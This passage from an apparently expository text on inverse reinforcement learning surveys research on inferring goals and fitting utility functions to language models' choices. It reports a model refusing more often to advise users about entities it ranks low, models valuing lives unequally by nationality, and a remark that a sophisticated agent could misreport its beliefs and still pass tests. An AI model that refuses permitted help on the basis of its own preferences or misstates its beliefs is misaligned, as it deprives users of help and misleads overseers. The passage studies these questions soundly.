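The difficulty with CoinRun is an example of a general problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Researchers who only want to imitate an expert can use any reward function that reproduces the expert's behaviour, but those who want to know what the agent prefers need the correct one.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given policy optimal. A reward function does so if, in every state, no other action would bring a higher expected return than the one the policy chooses. Expected return is a weighted sum of rewards, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality, and usually many reward functions satisfy them all.

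Suppose an agent lives on a row of three squares. At each step it can stay put or move one square, and it receives the reward of the square it ends up on. From any square, it walks to the right-hand end and stays there. With a discount of 0.9, this policy is optimal whenever the three rewards satisfy

r₂ ≤ r₃ and r₁ ≤ 0.1·r₂ + 0.9·r₃

Rewards of 0, 0 and 1 satisfy both conditions, which would mean that the agent's goal is to be at the end. But so do 1, 2 and 3, which reward each step towards the end, and 0, −5 and 1, which penalise the middle square but still make it worth crossing. Rewards of 0, 0 and 0 also fit, because they make every action equally good.

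Ng and Russell suggest choosing a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That would not have helped with CoinRun, because in the training levels any given policy earns nearly the same return whether the reward is for touching the coin or for reaching the end. The two rewards therefore fit the agent's behaviour equally well.

### Choosing the test environments

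Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity in inferring rewards from behaviour. The first is the choice of zero point and unit, which doesn't matter for rewards, just as it doesn't for utilities. The second does matter, and arises when two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in the environments an observer has seen but to different behaviour elsewhere. An experimenter can remove this second ambiguity by choosing new environments in which to observe the agent.

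In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a place x, and the path happens to pass through another place, y. The agent may care only about x, or it may also value y a little. The experimenter moves the walls and finds that the agent stops at y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, so it values both.

Amin and Singh prove that a few environments are enough to estimate the utility of every state if the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent choose which state in each pair to stay in. Each round uses one environment and halves the candidates for the best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. The experimenter then uses gambles between the best and worst states to measure the utility of each remaining state, just as gambles between an apple and a citrus fruit measured the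 utility of a banana. For 1,000 states, this takes 27 environments: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to measure the others to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Real experimenters have less control. When Amin and Singh could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze, even the best single maze left an error of more than 5 in the estimated rewards, where the highest reward was 10. They therefore recommend using a series of mazes, each chosen to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

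Their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally and has the same reward function everywhere. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch relax the first assumption for agents that randomise in a particular way. They show that observing such an agent in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can resolve the ambiguity. The second assumption fails for the maze network if its pull towards the cheese depends on how close the cheese looks. A single reward function inferred from its choices in different mazes would then not describe its behaviour well in any of them.

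The moved coin and the permeable wall are experiments of the kind Amin and Singh propose, because they separate goals that training did not distinguish. Adding moved coins to the training levels instead changes which goal the agent learns.

### Maximisers, minimisers and fixed responses

If we don't know how rational an agent is, testing it in more environments may not help us infer its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. A planner can be perfectly rational, biased or perverse. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

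Suppose an agent can press left or right and always presses right. At least three combinations produce this behaviour:

| Reward for right | Reward for left | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the action with the highest reward |
| −1 | 0 | Picks the action with the lowest reward |
| 0 | 0 | Ignores the reward and always presses right |

The same construction works for any policy. As described earlier, a designer can always reward a maximiser for following a given policy. If the designer reverses the sign of every reward, a minimiser will follow it too. An agent hard-wired with that policy follows it whatever the rewards are. All three make the same choices in every state, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their behaviour.

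Armstrong and Mindermann show that scientists' usual solution to this kind of problem, preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and planner. Any such program also determines the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. Each of the three combinations above adds only a few lines of code to a program for the policy, so all three are among the simplest explanations. For any sensible account of what a person wants, reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an opposite account that is about as simple.

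A realistic account of a person is probably longer, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument as a conjecture. The proofs also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the realistic account is very short.

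The three combinations are interchangeable for forecasting what the agent will do, but their differences matter to someone who wants to act on its behalf. An assistant that thought the person pressing right was a maximiser would make pressing right easier, whereas one that thought the person was a minimiser would try to prevent it. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the assistant does, its loss under some of them will be at least half the largest possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which observation can't supply. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

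Researchers can also examine an artificial agent's internals. Editing the maze network's activations redirected the agent, which is evidence against a fixed list of responses. Such methods are less likely to distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser, because picking the highest of several numbers is the same computation as picking the lowest of their negatives.

### Assumptions that are nearly right

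In practice, researchers assume that the agent is at least roughly rational. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list the three most common assumptions:

1. The agent acts optimally.
2. The agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(βQ). Here Q is the expected return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes.
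3. The agent maximises its return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

If either of the last two is exactly right, the observer can learn how the agent's reward function ranks every policy. Some ambiguity about the reward function remains, but it doesn't affect this ranking. For example, a designer can add reward for entering certain states and subtract a matching amount for leaving them without changing which policies are better.

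*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very mild errors in the assumed model of an agent's behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. Suppose an agent makes a single choice between left and right. Its reward slightly favours left, which alone would lead it to choose left 51% of the time, but a slight habit of choosing right lowers this to 49%. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that left is worth 0.04 less than right, when it is really worth 0.04 more. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1 that ignores units. The inferred function is at a distance of 1 from the true one, because it ranks every policy in the opposite order.

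A mistake about a near-tie loses little utility if β is 1. But the same choices could come from an agent with a β close to 0 and a much larger difference in utility between the options, and behaviour alone doesn't show which kind of agent it is.

A wrong guess about the discount factor can also make an observer infer the reverse of an agent's preference. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.7 chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 in three steps, which it values at 2 × 0.7³ = 0.69. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that the later reward is less than 1/0.9³ = 1.37. If both rewards were available immediately, the observer might wrongly expect the agent to choose the first. Similarly, an observer who assumed that the ε-greedy learner was a noisy maximiser would mistake the way it samples for a dislike of risk.

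### A score for goal-directedness

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the goal that best fits an agent's behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for how well a given goal fits, called maximum entropy goal-directedness. The score measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming that the agent pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

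To make predictions from a utility function U, they consider agents at every level of competence. For each level, they take the policy that achieves that expected utility but is otherwise as random as possible, so that it assumes nothing else about the agent. In the standard setting of reinforcement learning, these policies resemble the Boltzmann-rational ones, with β setting the competence. The score is

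score(U) = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a) − ln(1/n) ) ]

where π_β(a) is the probability that the model gave to the action the agent took, n is the number of actions available, and the sum covers all the agent's decisions. The average, E, is over the agent's actual behaviour. The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions and takes the better one 90% of the time. The model that predicts it best also gives the better action a probability of 90%. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.33, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for random guessing. The agent's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats. An agent that takes the better action 80% of the time scores 0.19, one that always takes it scores 0.69, and one that chooses at random scores 0. Multiplying the utilities by a constant doesn't change the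 score, and an agent can't score above zero for a goal it can't affect.

An agent that takes the worse action 90% of the time also scores 0.37, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such agents a negative score instead, but that would mean deciding in advance that the agent is not a minimiser. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and actions, so scores from tasks of different sizes are hard to compare.

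The score can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same actions. In the original training levels, the CoinRun agent would have scored about the same for seeking the coin as for running right. If we don't specify a utility function, the method uses the highest-scoring candidate from a set. But if that set includes rewards for following the agent's own policy, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's construction, then any agent that always makes the same choice in a given situation gets the maximum score. The score also doesn't show whether the agent predicts outcomes, since a table of fixed responses scores as high as a planner that makes the same choices.

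### Tests on language-model agents

A low score can mean that an agent lacks ability rather than a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

In one task, the model is given three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but each reading has a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For a block of 7.5 cm, one reading is typically off by 0.75 cm and the average of 25 readings by 0.15 cm. The researchers separately test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task, then simulate how tall its towers would be if it always measured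 that accurately. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated ones 17 cm and the model's own 16.5 cm, its score would be (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025, and most fell short of a full score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and prompting them to try harder helped only somewhat. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

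A model with a low score may still be pursuing a goal. An expected utility maximiser that assigned a small disutility to each measurement would also stop early, once the expected benefit of another reading no longer exceeded that disutility. The formula gives no weight to effort, so stopping early is scored as a lack of goal-directedness.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested the behaviour of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and examined its internals. The model had to navigate text versions of small mazes to a goal square. It made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that, unlike the CoinRun agent, the model was not relying on a fixed preference for one direction.

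In some mazes, the model had to fetch a key to open a door, and it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but three-quarters of those went towards the key. When a maze had two equally short routes to the goal, one with a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of attempts.

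These results resemble those of the agent that hoarded keys, but they are weaker evidence that the model values keys. When the two routes are equally short, the model can take the one with the key without travelling any further. The model may also have learned from text about games that keys are usually worth having, in which case it was acting on a mistaken belief about what the key was for.

Arghal and colleagues used probes to look for the model's beliefs. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze from its activations, including approximate positions for the model and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the map and plans. If a model walks away from the goal but its internal map puts the goal in that direction, the mistake probably comes from the map, which behaviour alone could not show. The map was clearest before the model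 wrote out its reasoning. Afterwards, the activations carried more information about the next move and less about the maze as a whole.

### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such measurement is objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or an end to its hunger, or to get there before another mouse. An observer has to decide which of these to count as separate goals before measuring anything. If two mice compete, each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes how well a particular model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

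They are also sceptical of inferring goals from a system's internals, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and used a classifier to predict from each network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. But this is much harder than reading one network's activations as it runs, as the Sokoban probes did, and interventions supported those readings.

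The objection about the mouse's many possible goals is harder to answer in general, but it matters less for forecasting. If two descriptions of a goal predict different behaviour in some situation, an experimenter can create that situation, as Langosco and colleagues did with the permeable wall. If they always predict the same behaviour, a forecaster doesn't need to choose between them. But someone who wants to give the mouse what it wants must choose, and faces the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's observer.

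Rajcic and Søgaard consider the reply that these measures are useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory. They are open to it if researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions are appropriate. They would rather run agents in realistic simulations and watch what they do, though they acknowledge that a simulation may not cover the ways people later use the agents. Langosco and colleagues show that "move right" fits the CoinRun agent's behaviour better than "reach the coin" or "reach the wall", but they accept that some other goal they haven't tested might fit it too.

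## Utility functions fitted to language models' choices

Observers could infer the CoinRun agent's goal only from where it ran, but they can ask a language model which of two outcomes it prefers. After asking thousands of such questions, they can fit a utility function to the answers. Several groups have done this since early 2025. The fitted functions usually predict further answers of the same kind well, but they are much worse at predicting what the models do in other settings.

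Developers first train a language model to predict text, then use reward from human raters or automated graders to adjust how it responds. A preference in the model's answers may come from either stage, so the results are better evidence about trained agents in general than about the effects of reward. They also can't easily show whether a model's utility function matches its reward, because trainers are unlikely to have rewarded it for preferring one imaginary state of the world to another.

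### Forced choices and random utility

Much of the later work follows the method that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two of these at a time, labelled A and B, and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They used an algorithm to pick the most informative of the 124,750 possible pairs. They presented each selected pair several times in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

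Forced choices make preferences look complete whether or not they are, as does any test based on observed choice. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), who compared ways of questioning 24 models, argue that forced choices mix genuine preferences with artefacts of the format. Presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders balances out a bias towards one answer position, but can also hide it. A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome is labelled A, chooses each outcome half the time, which looks the same as indifference.

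Because the answers vary, the researchers fitted a random utility model. In such a model, each option has a fixed utility plus some random noise, and the agent picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. Mazeika and colleagues used a version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the noise follows a normal distribution. Each outcome has a mean utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

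P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Suppose x has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while y has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The difference between the means is 0.5, and the square root of 0.09 + 0.16 is also 0.5, so the probability is Φ(1), or about 84%. An analyst chooses the means and variances that best fit some of the answers, then checks how well they predict the rest.

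The sizes of these utilities come from how reliably the model chooses, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's come from choices between gambles, and the two methods can give different answers. Suppose someone picks apples over bananas exactly as reliably as bananas over citrus fruit. With equal noise, the random utility model puts bananas halfway between the other two, at 0.5. But the person in the earlier example was indifferent between a banana and a 75% chance of an apple, which gave bananas a utility of 0.75. So a language model might not value a lottery at the average of its outcomes' fitted utilities, and checking whether it does is a real test.

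### Coherence in larger models

Mazeika and colleagues questioned 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones. They sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cyclic preferences. A model that chose at random within each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of the sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

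The models also chose between lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. Each lottery was given its own fitted utility, as if it were just another outcome. In larger models, this utility came closer to the expected utility of the lottery's prizes. The same was true when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of each Democratic candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

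These are impressive results for systems that nobody designed to have a utility function. However, success with lotteries was measured by average error, which could be small even if a model made systematic mistakes of the kind Allais described, so a test of the independence axiom has to look for those mistakes directly. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested all four axioms separately, but for continuity and independence it told the models to act as money-maximising agents, so those scores reflect both a model's preferences and its ability to follow the instruction. According to *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026), earlier tests of the four axioms found widespread violations, though fewer when models reasoned more before answering.

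Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time, so the fitted function has some predictive value when a model can answer freely.

Another experiment offered $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely, as human choices often do. Under hyperbolic discounting, a payment n months away is worth its amount divided by 1 + kn. With k at 0.1, $1,500 in six months is worth 1,500/1.6, or about $938, so the agent takes $1,000 now. If both payments move a year further away, the smaller is worth 1,000/2.2, or about $455, and the larger 1,500/2.8, or about $536. The agent now prefers to wait for the larger sum, but it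 will change its mind as the dates approach. An agent with a fixed discount factor γ would never do this, because the extra year shrinks both values by the same proportion. GPT-4o's choices on any one day could still be consistent, but no discounted sum with a fixed γ describes them. (Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve at all.)

The fitted functions also contained values that developers presumably did not intend. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, though the model may deny this preference if asked directly. Models' utilities grew more alike as the models became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training text. If so, these values come more from training to predict text than from training by reward.

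### Several orderings in one model

Rare cycles do not prove that a single utility function produces the choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This is because the utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and a wider gap makes the choice more reliable if the noise is the same for every option.

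Strong stochastic transitivity requires that a model which chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it chooses A over C only 60% of the time, it violates the condition, but its majority choices still rank A above B above C. A model can therefore violate the condition often while its majority choices hardly ever form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models had to choose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. In nearly all cases, the inconsistencies in their choices were larger than any single ordering with independent, identical noise could produce. The inconsistencies remained when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the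 options fixed. Some choices formed cycles. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

The disagreement with Mazeika and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Chawla and colleagues tested seven fairly small models, with at most 35 billion parameters, and Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models. Chawla and colleagues also assume that the Thurstonian model must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which is true only if every option has the same amount of noise. Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 2. The formula gives an 84% chance of choosing A over B, 60% for B over C and only 69% for A over C, because C's utility varies so much. These choices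 violate strong stochastic transitivity even though they come from one utility function and contain no cycle. However, no choice of means and variances can produce majority cycles like GPT-OSS-20B's.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model holds several consistent orderings and draws one of them each time it answers. Suppose it is equally likely to use the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB, each listed from best to worst. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The model's majority choices then form a cycle, even though each answer comes from a transitive ranking. Political theorists call this the voting paradox. Chawla and colleagues suggest that it could arise in a language model because the training text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and the feedback comes from many raters who may also disagree. They present their proposal as an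 as-if description and make no claim about mechanism.

The mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ordering did. On the runaway-car dilemmas, fitting one DeepSeek model's choices took the equivalent of nearly five orderings, while fitting those of Google's Gemma 4 took one. But fitting OLMo 3's comparisons of city populations also took nearly five, even though those questions have right answers and don't involve values. Several orderings may therefore reflect different ways of guessing as much as different sets of values. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put nearly all its weight on one ordering, so something other than a mix of orderings probably caused the violations there.

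A later test was less favourable to the mixture idea. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two moral violations was worse. They read the probability of each answer from the model's output instead of repeating each question. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 60% of these sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely answer to every question. The share fell to 13% when the researchers counted only sets in which the model gave the ranking's answer a probability of at least 90% on every pair.

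Only 22% fitted a mixture of rankings. This is lower than the figure for a single ranking because a mixture limits the probabilities more tightly than a rule about majorities does. If the rankings a model draws put A above B 90% of the time and B above C 90% of the time, at least 80% of them must do both, so the model must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 55% of the time, its majority choices still clearly rank A above B above C, but it can't be drawing from a mixture of consistent rankings.

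In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping the order of the two options changed either the model's ranking or the places where its choices failed to form one. In one set, xAI's Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation with the options in one order and as the second least bad with the order reversed.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, which hid nearly all of this. Averaged this way, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture, including Gemini, which had not fitted a mixture in any individual set. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets.

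This is a warning about Mazeika and colleagues' method, which also averages over the order of the options. Averaging is the right correction if a model has a stable preference plus a constant pull towards whichever option comes first, because the pull cancels out. If the preference changes with the order, the average describes choices the model never makes in either order. However, Wasson and colleagues' models had to answer immediately, and might have been more stable if they had been able to reason first.

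### Risk aversion and irrelevant options

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the random utility model is, in a narrow sense, exactly how a language model chooses. The network computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next word or symbol. The usual procedure then picks symbol i with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where u is the logit and τ, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. This is mathematically the same as adding random noise of a particular shape to each logit and taking the highest total. So within a single prompt, a language model always has a "utility function" over its possible one-symbol answers, and the ranking it gives is always transitive. That would be true of a network with random weights. The only open question is whether the utilities stay the same from one prompt to the next.

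Buchanan and Foster tested this with investments. They gave 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, pairs of portfolios with a stated expected return and standard deviation, and asked for a one-letter choice. Every model consistently favoured a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. On a transitivity scale where 1 means no violations, eleven models scored between 0.957 and 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857. These scores are averaged over the two orders of presentation, so Wasson and colleagues' warning applies to them too.

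The models did badly when an irrelevant detail changed. When options A and B were the same portfolio, nine of the twelve models put nearly all their probability on one letter. This preference for a letter does no harm when the portfolios are identical, but it could decide a close choice between different ones.

Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others on return and risk. If each portfolio has a fixed utility, this should leave the odds between the first two unchanged. (This condition on the menu of options, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is separate from the independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.) Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, where 1 means no change. A score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change in the odds, enough to turn even odds into 15 to 1. The researchers conclude that a model's ranking of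 portfolios is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. This is a problem for fitting random utility models, because the strength of preference determines the sizes of the fitted utilities.

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that the value of a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ is

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

An agent with β = 0 cares only about expected return, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All 12 models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. The least and most cautious models would make opposite choices between a safe portfolio with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. With β at 0.003, the safe portfolio has a value of 6 − 0.003 × 136 = 5.6 and the risky one 12 − 0.003 × 1,044 = 8.9. With β at 0.011, the values are 4.5 and 0.5.

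The hot stove effect can't explain the models' cautious choices, because the prompt states the risks and the models don't have to learn them from experience. A concave utility function is a more natural explanation here than it was for the ε-greedy learner. But the models may instead be reproducing the cautious advice common in writing about personal finance. That would lead to the same choices in this experiment but might not lead to similar caution in other gambles.

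Buchanan and Foster also trained one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to copy the choice probabilities of an investor with a chosen β. They trained it once with a nearly neutral target of 0.0001 and once with a more cautious 0.0045, and its choices closely matched the target each time. Training can therefore give a language model a particular as-if utility function, at least over portfolios, when the trainers specify the choices they want. This method is more direct than reward, which only scores what the model does.

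### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a fitted utility function described what a model is trying to bring about, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced-choice procedure with four kinds of outcome: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting.

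Each model then entered imaginary competitions in which it wrote an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation from Chinese. According to the prompt, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as a conservation project that would save 60 giant pandas, if the model's entry won. The outcome came from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which incentive each was written under.

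| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to try harder against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from 50%, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. It was no higher when the gap in utility between the two outcomes was larger. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse than usual and that the judges could tell. Entries written under the instruction to try harder easily beat those written under the ordinary prompt, while entries written for a highly ranked outcome did no better than the ordinary ones, so the models were not already doing their best. Letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference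 either.

An agent that maximised the fitted utility would make the effort to write a better essay without being told to try harder, because a better essay saves more lives. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that a model will act to bring those outcomes about, and that apparently misaligned preferences, such as valuing some nationalities above others, are not necessarily a safety concern.

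The models may not have believed the offer, since no sponsor existed and they might well have suspected this. A reader raises this objection in *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about the study, and gets two answers. The first is that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the work. The second is that when the models reasoned in writing, they seldom expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to treat the offer as real.

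The first answer shows that the models responded to the sponsor's offer, but not that they believed it. Developers train models to avoid helping with weapons research, among other things, so a model could write a worse essay simply because the prompt mentions a bioweapon, whether or not it thought anyone would pay for one. The second answer is better evidence, although a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what affects its behaviour.

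Disbelief in the offer would also have to be fairly strong to explain the result. Suppose extra effort raises a model's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, the outcome is worth 100 units of utility to it, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that the offer is real. The effort is then worth 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1 units, so a maximiser would make it unless it disliked the effort by more than that. The forced choices did not measure dislike of effort, so a defender of the fitted utilities can always assume that it is large enough. But then the fitted function leaves out something that strongly affects what the model does.

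A different defence seems more plausible. Developers want an assistant to do equally good work for everyone, so a model may have learned to do what the user asks to a normal standard whatever the stakes. Such a model could still maximise a utility function in which following instructions counts for far more than pandas. That would be consistent with the strong effect of telling it to try harder, but an observer could not have found that utility function by asking the model about pandas.

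The experiment does not show what the most capable models would do, because Zhou and Ackerman could not afford to test them. It also used only writing tasks. They report in the same post that an earlier attempt with standard science, mathematics and coding tests failed because even the strongest encouragement did not raise the scores.

### Stated beliefs and actions

To infer an agent's utilities from its choices, an observer usually has to know what probabilities the agent assigns to outcomes. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models act on the probabilities they state when asked. They point out that it is hard to give a model credible incentives in a simulation, and their method avoids this problem by making no assumption about the model's preferences.

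The study tested four systems: GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with extended reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. In one conversation, the model was given a description of a patient and estimated the probability that the patient had a certain condition. In a separate conversation, it was given the same description and decided whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or make no diagnosis. With four medical tasks, there were 16 combinations of system and task.

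If the stated probability is the model's real belief, it should reflect all the model's information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states a probability of 30% for each of 200 patients but diagnoses only half of them. If 40% of the patients it diagnosed turn out to be ill, compared with 20% of the others, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out. No utility function can explain this, because each action has the same expected utility for two patients with the same probability of illness. Random variation in the decisions can't explain it either, since it would be unrelated to who is ill.

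All 16 combinations failed this test, though often by a small margin. Using the decision along with the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by about 15% on average for Llama, but by only 5% or 6% for the other three systems.

The second test was whether, as the stated probability of illness rises, decisions shift towards actions that are better if the patient is ill. The models did better on this test than on the first. The shift was clear in nine combinations of model and task, and the results in six others were compatible with a weak version of the condition. Only Llama, on the task about children with fever, clearly violated it.

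A model that fails the first test could still be maximising expected utility, using probabilities that differ from the ones it states. Passing both tests would not prove much, since Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport its beliefs and still pass. But the failures do undermine any utility function that an observer infers from the stated probabilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues infer one this way in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, where they estimate the utility losses from different mistakes that best explain a model's decisions given its stated probabilities.

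Suppose a model starts to diagnose a disease once its stated probability reaches 20%. An observer who assumes that it maximises expected utility would infer that it weights a miss four times as heavily as a false alarm, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If the model was actually acting on a probability of 40%, the correct ratio is only 1.5. The observer would have greatly overestimated the weight on a miss, solely by relying on the stated probability.

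### What a fitted utility predicts

Fitted utilities are most reliable for choices that closely resemble the ones used to fit them. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute measured how quickly this reliability declines as the choices become less similar. They had five models choose between 72 entities that might receive donations, and used the choices to rank the entities for each model. They then looked for signs of each ranking in separate conversations, without instructing the models to act on it.

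When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice followed their rankings almost exactly. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was between 0.94 and 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83, so their preferences affected how they treated users who had not asked about those preferences.

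The link nearly disappeared when the models had to perform tasks. In one experiment, a user said that correct answers to a reading test would earn money for a named entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the entity highly, one was less accurate, and two showed no relationship. On longer tasks that required the models to act as agents, Slama and colleagues found no effect of preference. These results and Zhou and Ackerman's experiment suggest that the fitted function predicts what a model will recommend much better than how well the model will perform.

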